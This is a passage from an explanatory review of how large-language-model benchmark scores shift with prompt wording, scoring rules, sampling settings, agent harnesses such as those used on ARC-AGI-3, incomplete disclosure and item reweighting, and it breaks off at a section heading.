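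Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It answered 99.2% correctly in at least one version, but only 38.2% in every version. This worst-case figure falls as testers add variants, and it doesn't mean that Phi-4 would score that low on a reworded test. The model got 55.2% of the problems right as originally worded but wrong in at least one variant. If it had failed one of 20 variants on each of those problems, rewording would have lowered its average accuracy by less than 3 points.

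The results for each kind of rewording suggest that the real loss was larger than that. Pooled over all models and tests, adding whitespace made 11.7% of previously correct answers wrong, and turning a problem into a series of smaller questions made 48.9% wrong. If Phi-4 lost answers at those rates, it would score about 82% with the first change and 48% with the second, not counting the few wrong answers it would correct. Its actual losses were probably smaller, because the pooled rates include much weaker models.

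The share of problems affected by a single rewording is more relevant to a user who will ask a question once. In a calculation based on about 13 variants per problem, the answers to two thirds of problems changed from right to wrong or the reverse in at least one variant. One variant chosen at random revealed 30% of these problems, so a single rewording changed the result on about one problem in five. At least one of ten variants changed it on more than three in five.

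Measured as a share of the problems each model originally got right, the best models' scores depend least on wording. Phi-4 failed at least one variant of 59% of the GSM8K problems it had originally answered correctly. For Mistral-7B, which started at 48.4% and answered only 2.8% of the problems correctly in every version, that share was 94%. Thakur and colleagues conclude the opposite, because the best models lose many correct answers and gain few. But a model that starts at 93.4% can't gain more than 6.6 points.

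The size of all these effects depends on whether the variants preserve the answer, and no human has checked the models that validated the variants and marked the replies. One published variant may not preserve it. The original problem states or implies the thickness of four books and asks for the total. The variant is a series of questions about the books, and Phi-4 answers that there is "insufficient information". The printed version of the variant is abridged, but it contains no measurements, so Phi-4 may have been right. This kind of rewording also made the most answers wrong. Other kinds have names such as "content removal" and "added ambiguity", which do not sound as if they preserve the meaning.

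Faulty variants would distort the worst-case figures most, because one faulty variant in 20 can make a whole problem count as failed. Thakur and colleagues repeated the experiment with other models writing, validating and marking. The share of problems that a model got right originally but wrong in some variant fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. The models' ranking by fragility hardly changed, so comparisons between models are more trustworthy than the absolute rates.

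### When the scoring method produces the effect

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies comes from scoring methods that miss correct replies. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. On the multiple-choice tests, they first scored the open models in the traditional way, by comparing the probabilities of the answer options. They then let the models write their answers and had an LLM judge compare each answer with the correct one.

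The templates required different forms of reply. In one, the model had to write "I have chosen option" followed by its choice. A model that follows this instruction will give nearly all of its next-token probability to "I". Suppose "I" gets 99.5%, A gets 0.2%, and C, the correct answer, gets 0.1%. A program that compares only the letters' probabilities will record A and mark the item wrong, even if the model would have gone on to write "I have chosen option C". Another template might make a bare letter the natural next token, and the same model would then be marked correct.

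On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy under traditional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Random guessing among four options also gives 25%, so the score with the worst template contained almost no information about what the model knew. With the LLM judge, accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

Rankings also became more stable. For the four open models, the average rank correlation between templates on ARC-Challenge rose from 0.30 to 0.92. Two of the four, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, were less than a point apart with the judge, and occasional swaps between them would be enough to explain why the correlation was not 1. For the same four models, the correlation rose less on other tests, from 0.42 to 0.74 on OpenbookQA, another science test, and from 0.15 to 0.50 on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level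 questions. Rankings on harder material therefore remained unstable even with better scoring.

The judge reads a full written answer while the traditional method uses probabilities, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of the judge from the benefit of letting the model write. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a program that recognises equivalent mathematical expressions gave the same rank correlation as the judge, 0.96, which suggests that a judge isn't always necessary.

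Scoring may also have inflated the earlier results. Hua and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, a relative of the model with the 76-point gap. Its standard deviation across templates fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 when the judge scored its answers. Sclar and colleagues had mostly scored by comparing option probabilities, but their prompts included worked examples showing the expected form of answer, which leaves less room for this kind of error.

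The separator experiment offers a stronger hint. On ARC-Challenge, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% when Su and colleagues tested it with a standard harness and 83% when Hua and colleagues tested it with the judge. Gemma-2-9B averaged 61% and 90%. The prompts differed as well as the scoring, but the harness probably marked the models wrong on many questions they could have answered correctly.

But at least some of the separator's effect arises inside the model. When Llama-3.1-8B was tested on looking up an entry in a list, its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. When Su and colleagues replaced a space with a line break, a measure of how strongly the model attended to the relevant entry rose by 25%.

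### Stable averages and unstable answers

The claim that prompt sensitivity is mostly an artifact holds better for averages than for individual answers. To check the LLM judge, Hua and colleagues had three students grade answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the answer was correct with some templates and wrong with others (14% on ARC-Challenge and 48% on GPQA Diamond).

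The model tested on the ARC-Challenge sample was Gemma-2-9B, whose average accuracy on the full test had a standard deviation of only 0.5 points. Individual answers can change while the average stays stable because gains and losses cancel out. If 140 items in a test of 1,000 were each right half the time, independently of one another, the total score would have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. A company choosing between models may care only about that total, but a user can still get a wrong answer because of how they phrased one of those 140 questions.

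Recent reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, can have average scores that stay very stable when the prompt is reworded. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight of them 1,037 questions from past versions of the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. One prompt simply asked for the answer. Another told the model that it was an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and told it how to eliminate wrong options. The last asked for only a letter, although the models could still reason before giving it.

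No model's accuracy differed significantly among the three. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. Because a test that is too small can miss a real difference, Ku also checked whether the data ruled out differences of more than 2 points. The data ruled them out in all nine comparisons for GPT-5 and all nine for Claude Opus 4, but in none for the two smallest models, which got about 60% of the questions right.

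A short test can suggest a much larger prompt effect than a longer one. On a separate test of 77 questions, DeepSeek-R1 Distill Llama 8B, one of the small models, scored 53.2% with the simple prompt and 70.1% with the letter-only prompt, and the differences among the three prompts were statistically significant. On the 1,037 questions, its scores were all between 61.7% and 63.2%.

The other small model, DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B, had a stable average score even though its answers were very unstable. When Ku shuffled the answer options, the model got 150 questions wrong that it had previously got right and 158 right that it had previously got wrong, so its score rose by less than a point. Shuffling was probably not the main cause of these changes, because the model gave the same answer all five times to only 35% of the questions when the prompt was identical. Without such repeats, a tester could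 mistake this randomness for prompt sensitivity.

Even the strongest models in the study were less consistent than their averages suggest. GPT-5 got 97.3% of the 1,037 questions right on the first of five identical attempts, but it gave the same answer all five times on only 92.8% of the questions, so it was right every time on at most 92.8%.

### Right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses consistency as its main measure. It contains 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The tasks are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers in all. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but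 passed only 86% of families on average.

The drop comes partly from prompts that models consistently get wrong. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 main models, scored 97.8% on single tries. If its failures had been independent across tries, it would have passed about 70% of families. It passed 92.4% because its failures were concentrated in a few prompts that it got wrong almost every time. Requiring four correct tries at the same prompt lowered its score only to 97.5%, so nearly all of its drop came from requiring success on all four prompts in a family. Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every try, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

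Some of the drop probably reflects differences in difficulty rather than wording. Kelly and colleagues designed the variants to keep the skill and difficulty the same, but not necessarily the answer. A variant can rename the objects, reorder the clauses or change the layout of an image. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. Models failed it in 78 of 108 tries, and failed the other three prompts only 11 times in total. A variant that so many models fail is probably harder than the others in its family, which makes it more like a separate question than a rewording.

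The tasks are also not typical of everyday requests. Kelly and colleagues kept a prompt only if at least one model in a panel had failed it at least once. Images appear in 58% of the prompts, and errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. On text-only families, the nine best models had pass rates between 83% and 97%.

People would also find the standard demanding. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, but all four people who tried a question got it right in only 63% of cases. They did not attempt the variants, so there is no human score for a whole family.

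The LSAT and Humanity's First Exam results are compatible because a different instruction can leave a model's average unchanged even if the model fails some questions repeatedly and others occasionally. The average is usually enough to compare two models' knowledge of law or astronomy, but the pass rate over repeated tries is more informative for a task that software will carry out thousands of times without supervision.

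### Where the results disagree

Some of the other apparent contradictions arise because the studies measured different things. Thakur and colleagues found that the kinds of rewording that do the most damage are largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between models. Cao and colleagues found very little agreement between models on which of eleven versions of a query was worst, and Sclar and colleagues found that a layout that suits one model often doesn't suit another. The first result averages each kind of rewording over many problems, while the other two concern particular versions of a query and particular layouts. We can therefore know that chains of questions are generally risky and still be unable to predict which sentence will cause a given model to fail.

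The results for GPT-5 are harder to reconcile. In Brittlebench, adding context such as a persona lowered its score by up to 4.8 points, and paraphrasing lowered it by 5.7. On the LSAT, the expert persona lowered its score by 0.2 points. GPT-5 used minimal reasoning in Brittlebench and its normal reasoning on the LSAT, which could account for the difference. But Ku changed only the instructions, while Romanou and colleagues also reworded the questions, and the tests themselves were different. Running the Brittlebench paraphrases on GPT-5 with reasoning turned on would show how much of the gap reasoning explains.

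Results conflict most clearly on ordinary rewording. Brittlebench's paraphrases lowered the open models' accuracy by at most 1.2 points on average, while every kind of rewording in BenchDrift made at least 11.7% of correct answers wrong. Part of the difference arises because Brittlebench reports the net change in accuracy, while BenchDrift counts losses and gains separately. Rewriting a problem in symbols, for instance, made 25.3% of correct answers wrong and 20.1% of wrong answers right. Llama-3.1-8B, which both studies tested, scored 62.2% on BenchDrift's original MMLU questions. At those rates, it would lose 15.7 points and gain 7.6, for a net loss of about 8.

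That is still far more than the average loss of zero that Brittlebench found when it paraphrased questions for the same model. BenchDrift's rewordings are often more drastic, since they include personas, programming notation and chains of questions, and some may have changed the problem. A human check of a few hundred BenchDrift variants, starting with the kinds that turned the most correct answers into wrong ones, would help to show how much of the difference comes from changed problems and how much from more drastic rewording.

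## Experiments that change the scoring, sampling and software

Changing the marking rule, the sampling settings or the software that runs the test can change a model's score, even when every question and instruction stays the same. Changing the software once moved a model's MMLU score by 15 points. The differences can be more than twice as large for agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task in many steps.

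### Scoring a multiple-choice answer

Symbol scoring compares the probabilities of the answer letters, while hybrid and cloze scoring compare those of the options' full text. The full-text methods need a correction for length, because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities and each extra token lowers it. Suppose the correct answer is "Cassiopeia", which a model splits into four tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, and another option is "Cygnus", which it splits into two with 0.5 each. The products are 0.13 for Cassiopeia and 0.25 for Cygnus, so the program picks Cygnus and marks the model wrong. If the program takes the average per token instead, Cassiopeia scores 0.6 and Cygnus 0.5, and the same model is marked correct.

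Under symbol scoring, a model's preference for a particular letter can distort its score. Alzahrani and colleagues tested this on 11 open models from 2023 by moving every correct MMLU answer to the same position. Llama2-7b scored 41.8% with the answers in their usual places, 66.4% when the correct answer was always A and 23.4% when it was always D. With every correct answer at A, it rose from last place to first, and 15 of the 55 pairs of models changed order. No sensible test would put every correct answer at A, so these results show how strong the bias was, not how much a reasonable choice of answer order would change the scores.

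Some changes that were easier to defend still altered the ranking. Yi-6b was third with ordinary letters but fell to seventh or eighth with cloze scoring or when rare symbols replaced the letters. Cloze scoring almost eliminates the bias towards a letter or position because the model never receives the list of options, but most models score worse with it. Alzahrani and colleagues recommend hybrid scoring as a compromise, but acknowledge that it isn't fully robust. Removing the line that names the subject, or ending the prompt with "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", hardly changed the ranking.

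That last result helps to explain a puzzle from 2023. Users of Hugging Face's leaderboard noticed that its MMLU score for LLaMA, Meta's model, was far below the one Meta had published. Staff ran eight models through three MMLU programs. The original program uses symbol scoring. Stanford's HELM gives a point only if the correct letter is the most probable of all tokens. The lm-evaluation-harness, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of each letter together with the text of its option. These are the scores of six of the models:

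| Model | Original | HELM | lm-evaluation-harness, January 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6% | 63.7% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.4% | 58.3% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8% | 57.1% | 52.7% |
| LLaMA-13B | 47.0% | 47.1% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA-7B | 35.1% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 26.2% | 25.6% | 33.3% |

Falcon-40B ranked third with the first two programs and first with the last. The gap between the best and worst of the eight models shrank from 38 points to 19, because the strong models lost points and those near random guessing gained them. Scores from the original program and HELM never differed by more than 2.4 points, probably because five worked examples had shown the models that a letter should come next.

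The experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of scoring, because the lm-evaluation-harness also left out the subject line and added the word "Choices". But Alzahrani and colleagues found that edits of this size had little effect, so the scoring rule is the more likely cause. The harness's developers later changed it to match the original program.

Most current tests let the model write its answer. When Hua and colleagues had an LLM judge mark written answers, scores became much more stable across templates. Written answers remove the choice between letters and full text, but the tester must then decide how to sample them.

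### Temperature and repeated attempts

To apply a temperature *T*, the software raises every token's probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so they add up to 1. If three possible tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at temperature 1, they have 91%, 7% and 2% at temperature 0.5, and 52%, 28% and 20% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token.

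Testers don't agree on a standard temperature. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, compares four libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. One library uses a default temperature of 0, two use 0.5 and one uses 1, and all four use different prompts. Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures with OpenAI's open model gpt-oss and got average scores from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much when it repeated the test with nothing changed.

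A spread of 6 points is unsurprising for a test with 198 questions, where each question is worth half a point. If a model has a 77% chance of answering each question correctly, chance alone gives repeated runs a standard deviation of 3 points. The standard deviation is smaller if the model reliably gets some questions right and others wrong. With a standard deviation of 2 points, eight identical runs would typically span almost 6 points. A company that ran the test once with each of two prompts could easily see a 4-point difference by chance and wrongly credit it to the higher-scoring prompt.

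Averaging several runs reduces the problem. Epoch AI says testers usually run a benchmark like this 8 to 32 times. If the standard deviation is 2 points, the average of eight runs has a standard error of 0.7 points. To measure the difference between two prompts to within one point, a tester would need about 31 runs with each.

Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical answers, because the serving software and the way it divides a model among processors can change them slightly. Some frontier models, including Claude Opus 5, no longer accept a temperature setting, so testers can't always fix it or match it between models, and may have to match other settings instead. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol identical prompts, "high" reasoning effort and a budget of 24,000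 tokens. Reasoning effort controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, but each company defines the levels for its own models. Two models set to "high" may therefore do very different amounts of reasoning.

The number of attempts can matter more than the temperature. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts does. Suppose model A always answers 70% of the items correctly and always fails the rest, while model B has an even chance on every item:

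| Rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt (pass@1) | 70% | 50% |
| At least one of five correct (pass@5) | 70% | 97% |
| All five correct | 70% | 3% |

B wins only under the second rule. That rule suits a job where something can recognise a correct answer, such as a programming task with automatic tests. It would be misleading for the planetarium, where a child asks once and can't tell which of five answers is right.

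A tester can estimate pass@k from a larger number of attempts, *n*, of which *c* succeeded:

```
pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the n − c failures) / (ways to choose k of all n attempts)
```

If three of ten attempts at an item succeeded, 21 of the 252 possible sets of five attempts contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. Treating the success rate as exactly 30% would give 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, and this shortcut gives too low a figure on average. A pass@5 score should not go in the same leaderboard column as a pass@1 score, because the model gets five chances and the score costs about five times as much to obtain.

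### The software around an agent

For a short question, the harness may do little more than send a prompt and mark the reply. An agent's harness also decides which tools the model can use, what it receives after each step, how it recovers from errors and when it must stop. The model has no memory between steps except what the harness gives back to it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, use this to argue that when models of similar ability work on long tasks, the harness often affects the score more than the choice of model does. They divide the variance of scores into three parts:

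```
Variance of scores = model + harness + (model × harness)
```

Some harnesses help some models more than others. Zhang and colleagues cite results from SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, where six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% with the same standard harness. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with that harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, its developer's own product. That 9.5-point increase is larger than the 4.9-point gap between the highest and lowest of the six models' scores.

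This comparison favours the paper's argument. It includes only models of similar ability, which keeps the effect of the model small, but doesn't restrict the harnesses in the same way. A harness built for general use and a product designed for coding can differ much more than six leading models do. The comparison also counts the combined effect of model and harness as part of the harness effect, although it depends equally on the model.

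A harness can change scores a lot without changing which model does better. In another of their examples, a smaller software test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one harness and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so Claude led by 22 points either way. The choice of harness was therefore neutral for ranking the two models, but not for a company that needed half the tasks done, because only Claude with the first harness reached 50%.

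Zhang and colleagues accept two ways to compare models. A tester can use one specified harness for every model, which gives a clear ranking for that harness only. Or the tester can run every model with every harness and report how often pairs of models swap order. The second method would also test their thesis, which would fail if models accounted for more variance than harnesses did.

Epoch AI similarly recommends a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product for finding out what is currently possible. It found that switching harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, another software test, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

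Scores can also depend on the service that connects the harness to the model. Epoch AI tested open models through several hosting companies, and each model's GPQA Diamond score varied by host. Some hosts cut replies short or refused requests when busy, and the experiment counted failed requests as wrong answers. Epoch AI normally removes such errors before it publishes a score, so the experiment exaggerates the effect on its published results. Other faults are harder to notice. When Epoch AI reached gpt-oss on Amazon's service through an intermediary, the reasoning-effort setting didn't reach the model, and the model performed the same at all three levels.

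### ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses

The clearest recent example involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games. A model must work out the rules and the goal by playing, and its score compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline. In November 2026, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's figure of 70.3% for the same model on the standard setup.

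The two setups differ mainly in what they let the model remember. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how this affected an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only its moves and brief notes. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises older material instead of deleting it, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with one sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a large gain itself.

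ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor at every level of reasoning effort, on games that the public can't see in full:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness adapted to the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

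With the standard harness, reasoning effort changed scores by up to 45 points, and low effort did worse than none. With the adapted harness, it changed them by only about 3 points. A tester who used only one harness would therefore misjudge how much reasoning effort matters with the other. At maximum effort, the adapted runs also cost less, at $17,332 against $26,098.

The adapted score is arguably the better measure of what the model can do. OpenAI trained its models to keep their reasoning and uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has a disadvantage that it wouldn't have in those products. Epoch AI warns that fitting a harness to each model risks tuning it to the test, but these settings aren't specific to puzzle games, and OpenAI already used them elsewhere.

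ARC Prize uses a standard harness to compare models through the same minimal interface, and thinks a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. If every company brought its own software, a high score could reflect good engineering around a weaker model. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own harness, compared with the model's existing result of 30.16%. The comparison is fair only if both figures come from the same games, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the leaderboard.

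But even a shared interface may suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features available for Claude. If so, the models had different support even though the rules looked identical.

The choice of harness probably decides which of two current leaders comes first. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, 8.7 points above GPT-6.2 Astra. ARC Prize's results list has Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, 2.28 points below GPT-6.2 Astra, presumably with an adapted setup. The adapted scores are too close to the maximum to separate strong models well, but they do support the conclusion that both models can play these games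 efficiently when the software preserves enough of their work.

The harness also affects how much progress people see. Comparing GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% gives a gain of 92 points, but the first score comes from the standard harness and the second from the adapted one. With the standard harness for both models, the gain was 55 points. The title of The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates the harness's role. With similar help from OpenAI's harness, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3% on the public games, so the newer model must account for much of the improvement.

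ARC Prize now publishes both scores with labels. This is better than publishing only one, because a developer who will use OpenAI's settings can look at the adapted score, and a researcher can see how models perform with less support.

### What published results leave out

Readers can make such distinctions only if testers say what they ran. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still couldn't tell which score to cite.

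They then checked the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older tests with fixed questions, along with the public code. Each paper got 0, 0.5 or 1 for how fully it disclosed each of five categories: the benchmark's version and items, the harness, the sampling settings, the cost and the reasons for failures. The harness category didn't apply to the older tests. The average score was 0.38 for the agent benchmarks and 0.66 for the older tests. None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the harness.

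These averages are rough. One auditor scored every paper in a single pass, using only the abstract and the code's documentation for two of them. Some of the scoring also looks inconsistent. MBPP, an older benchmark, got full marks for cost because its paper reported training computation, but the SWE-bench paper reported it too and got zero. Giving MBPP zero as well would lower the older tests' average to 0.59.

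The harness category raised the agent papers' average, which would fall from 0.38 to 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the category pulled the average down. The agent papers scored lowest on cost and on explaining failures. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so it can't show how well companies document the scores they publish today.

The template they propose for reporting results covers most of what a reader needs. It has no entry for reasoning effort or for what the harness keeps between steps, although these made a large difference on ARC-AGI-3. With those and a few other additions, a result should come with the following:

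| Part of the test | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Items | Benchmark version, number of items, how the tester selected them and any left out |
| Prompt | Template, worked examples and full system prompt |
| Model | Exact version, hosting company, interface and date of the run |
| Sampling | Temperature or reasoning effort, and token limits |
| Harness | Version, tools, step limit, what it keeps between steps and the computer environment |
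| Scoring | Rule or judge version, and the treatment of errors and unfinished replies |
| Attempts | Number per item, how the tester combined them and the spread between runs |
| Cost | Tokens, time and money |
| Failures | Number of each kind |

The date matters because a company can release a new model under an old name. Missing items matter too, because they can change a model's rank among close competitors. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems for two of its models because of technical difficulties. If a model solved 334 of those 477, or 70%, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. A reader can calculate that range only if the tester reports the omission.

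Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the 12 papers, so they think having harnesses record these details automatically would help more than stricter peer review. They wrote additions of about 30 lines each that do this in two existing harnesses. They accept either the text of the system prompt or a hash, a short code computed from that text. A hash lets readers check whether two tests used the same prompt, but they need the text itself to judge whether the prompt resembles the one in their own application.

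## Reanalyses and reviews of public test sets

If a tester keeps each model's score on every item, anyone can later reweight the items and recalculate the overall scores without running the models again. The wording, settings and answers stay the same, so any change in ranking comes from the weighting. Some of these recalculations have changed which model comes first, although one of the most striking results mainly reflects chance.

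### Reweighting four benchmarks

Ailem and colleagues reanalysed four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. The benchmarks test whether models can judge if one statement follows from another (ANLI), predict what is likely to happen next in a described scene (HellaSwag), answer questions about everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), and summarise news stories (CNN/Daily Mail). Each benchmark had between 1,005 and 1,221 items.

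They first sorted the items into clusters according to which models got them right. If the same models succeed on two items and the same models fail, the items tend to land in the same cluster, whatever they are about. They then tried three alternatives to equal weights:

- Keep only the most typical item in each cluster.
- Keep every item, but give more weight to those least like their cluster's typical item.
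- Keep every item, but give more weight to those most like it.

Some models moved as many as five places from their original rank. The first scheme changes the test's composition most, because a cluster of 300 items then counts no more than a cluster of 20. But it also leaves a much shorter test, so chance probably explains part of the movement. The other two schemes keep each cluster's share the same and only shift weight within clusters. None of the schemes imitates a real application's requests. The result shows that rankings can depend on how a test treats overlapping items, but a company can't use it to predict how far rankings would change for its own mix of requests.

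Topic often predicted the clusters poorly. On ANLI, the same models tended to fail items for which people had written similar explanations of a model's mistakes, such as a failure to add up some losses. Similarity in the items' text did not make shared failures more likely. A tester who sorts items only by topic could miss the groups that separate one model from another.

### Why random weights mostly measure chance

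Ailem and colleagues also drew 100,000 sets of random weights for each benchmark. A model's score changed by up to 10 points on three of the tests and by up to 3 on the summaries. On ANLI, the top two models changed places in about half the draws.

This looks like strong evidence that composition matters, but it largely restates the sampling error. The weights were uniform, meaning that every set of non-negative weights adding up to 1 was equally likely. Statisticians call this procedure the Bayesian bootstrap. Donald Rubin proposed it in 1981 as a way to estimate how uncertain a result is, given the sample it came from. For a test with *N* items and accuracy *p*, the two variances are almost identical:

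```
From uniform random weights:       p(1 − p) / (N + 1)
From drawing N new, similar items: p(1 − p) / N
```

With 1,200 items and 80% accuracy, both give a standard deviation of about 1.2 points. The highest and lowest of 100,000 draws are typically 8.8 standard deviations apart, or about 10 points. A test of this length would therefore show a 10-point range regardless of what its items covered. The range was smaller for the summaries because their scores measure overlap with a reference summary, and such scores usually vary less from item to item than scores of 0 or 1.

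The reversals have a similar explanation. Suppose that exactly one of two models is right on 15% of the items. Random weights will then reverse their order in about 46% of draws if the better model leads by 0.1 points, but in only about 4% if it leads by 2 points. The top two models on ANLI were therefore practically tied, and 1,200 items were too few to separate them. On the summaries there were effectively no reversals.

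Random weights also barely change the composition of a test. If a quarter of ANLI's items dealt with arithmetic, their share of the total weight would stay between 22.5% and 27.5% in about 95% of draws. A mix with half the weight on arithmetic, which a company might well need, would practically never occur. To test the effect of composition, researchers have to know which items are related and raise or lower their weights together.

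### BenchHub: labels for 839,000 items

*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025, revised in 2026) describes BenchHub, a collection that supplies such labels. BenchHub combines 54 benchmarks with 839,000 items in ten languages, mainly English and Korean. Each benchmark has labels for its task, answer format and use of tools, and each item has labels for subject, skill and whether it concerns a particular culture. A small language model assigned the item labels. On validation sets, it labeled subject correctly 87.1% of the time, skill 96.7% and cultural focus 98.6%.

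By these labels, 65.1% of the English items fall outside their benchmark's advertised subjects. ToolBench, for example, tests tool use but includes questions that depend on old basketball rosters. Some of these mismatches must be labelling errors, since about one subject label in eight is wrong.

Benchmarks with the same purpose can also have very different mixes of topics. People use MMLU, MixEval and Chatbot Arena to measure general ability. Humanities and social science make up more than half of MMLU and MixEval, but only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena. Fewer than 0.3% of MixEval's items concern values or alignment. KMMLU, a Korean counterpart to MMLU, is 76.1% science, technology, engineering and mathematics, so a model's scores on the Korean and English tests can differ because of the subjects as well as the language.

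To see how much such differences matter for real models, the study tested 15 open ones, from 4 billion to 80 billion parameters, on 32,954 English items. It then assembled 100 tests of 1,000 items for each of four mixes: random, balanced by subject, MixEval's and Chatbot Arena's. A model's accuracy varied across the four mixes by 3.39 points on average and by 4.95 at most. For Korean, the figures were 4.95 and 7.25.

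These shifts change the ranking only if they differ between models. The change in a model's distribution of ranks was statistically significant in 53.3% of the comparisons between two mixes. This is weak evidence that the changes were large, because 100 tests of each kind are enough to detect very small ones.

Comparing whole subjects has a larger effect. Between Science and Art & Sports, 31 of the 105 model pairs (29.5%) changed order, whereas two unrelated rankings would differ on about half. This comparison may be closer to the real situation for the many applications that deal with a single subject, although no general-purpose test would switch entirely from one subject to another. Models with nearly equal overall scores can also differ a good deal within subjects. Among pairs whose overall scores were within 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, while the median of their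 average gaps by subject was 4.70.

The study then built tests for five imagined applications. For an English legal chatbot, it selected items that involved law, reasoning and free-form answers. These are the top five models on that test and on a general one:

| Rank | Legal chatbot | General test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
| 2 | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
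| 3 | Olmo-3.1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
| 4 | Gemma-3-12B | Olmo-3.1-32B |
| 5 | Llama-3-70B | Llama-3-70B |

A company that picked the top-ranked model would choose a different, smaller one. But the list gives ranks without scores, so the top two could be too close for their order to mean much. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models stayed the same and only the lower ranks changed.

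All the items come from public benchmarks, and the study didn't check the rankings against the performance of any deployed application. A question filed under "legal chatbot", for example, may have been written for a legal exam rather than asked by a chatbot user. The study shows that the choice of items can change which model a company picks, but not whether the new choice would be better for the company. Its results held up with labelling errors of up to 1.5%, but the labelling error rate for subjects was much higher, at 12.9%.

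Pooling many benchmarks does solve one practical problem. Reweighting a single test makes it less precise, because a few items end up carrying much of the score. Its precision is roughly that of an equally weighted test with this many items:

```
Effective number of items = 1 / Σᵢ wᵢ²
```

If 50 of 1,000 items concern law and a company weights them to count for half the score, the effective sample size falls to 190. At 80% accuracy, the standard error rises from 1.3 percentage points to 2.9. With 54 benchmarks to draw on, the company can add legal items instead of relying so heavily on those 50.

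### How benchmark authors choose their items

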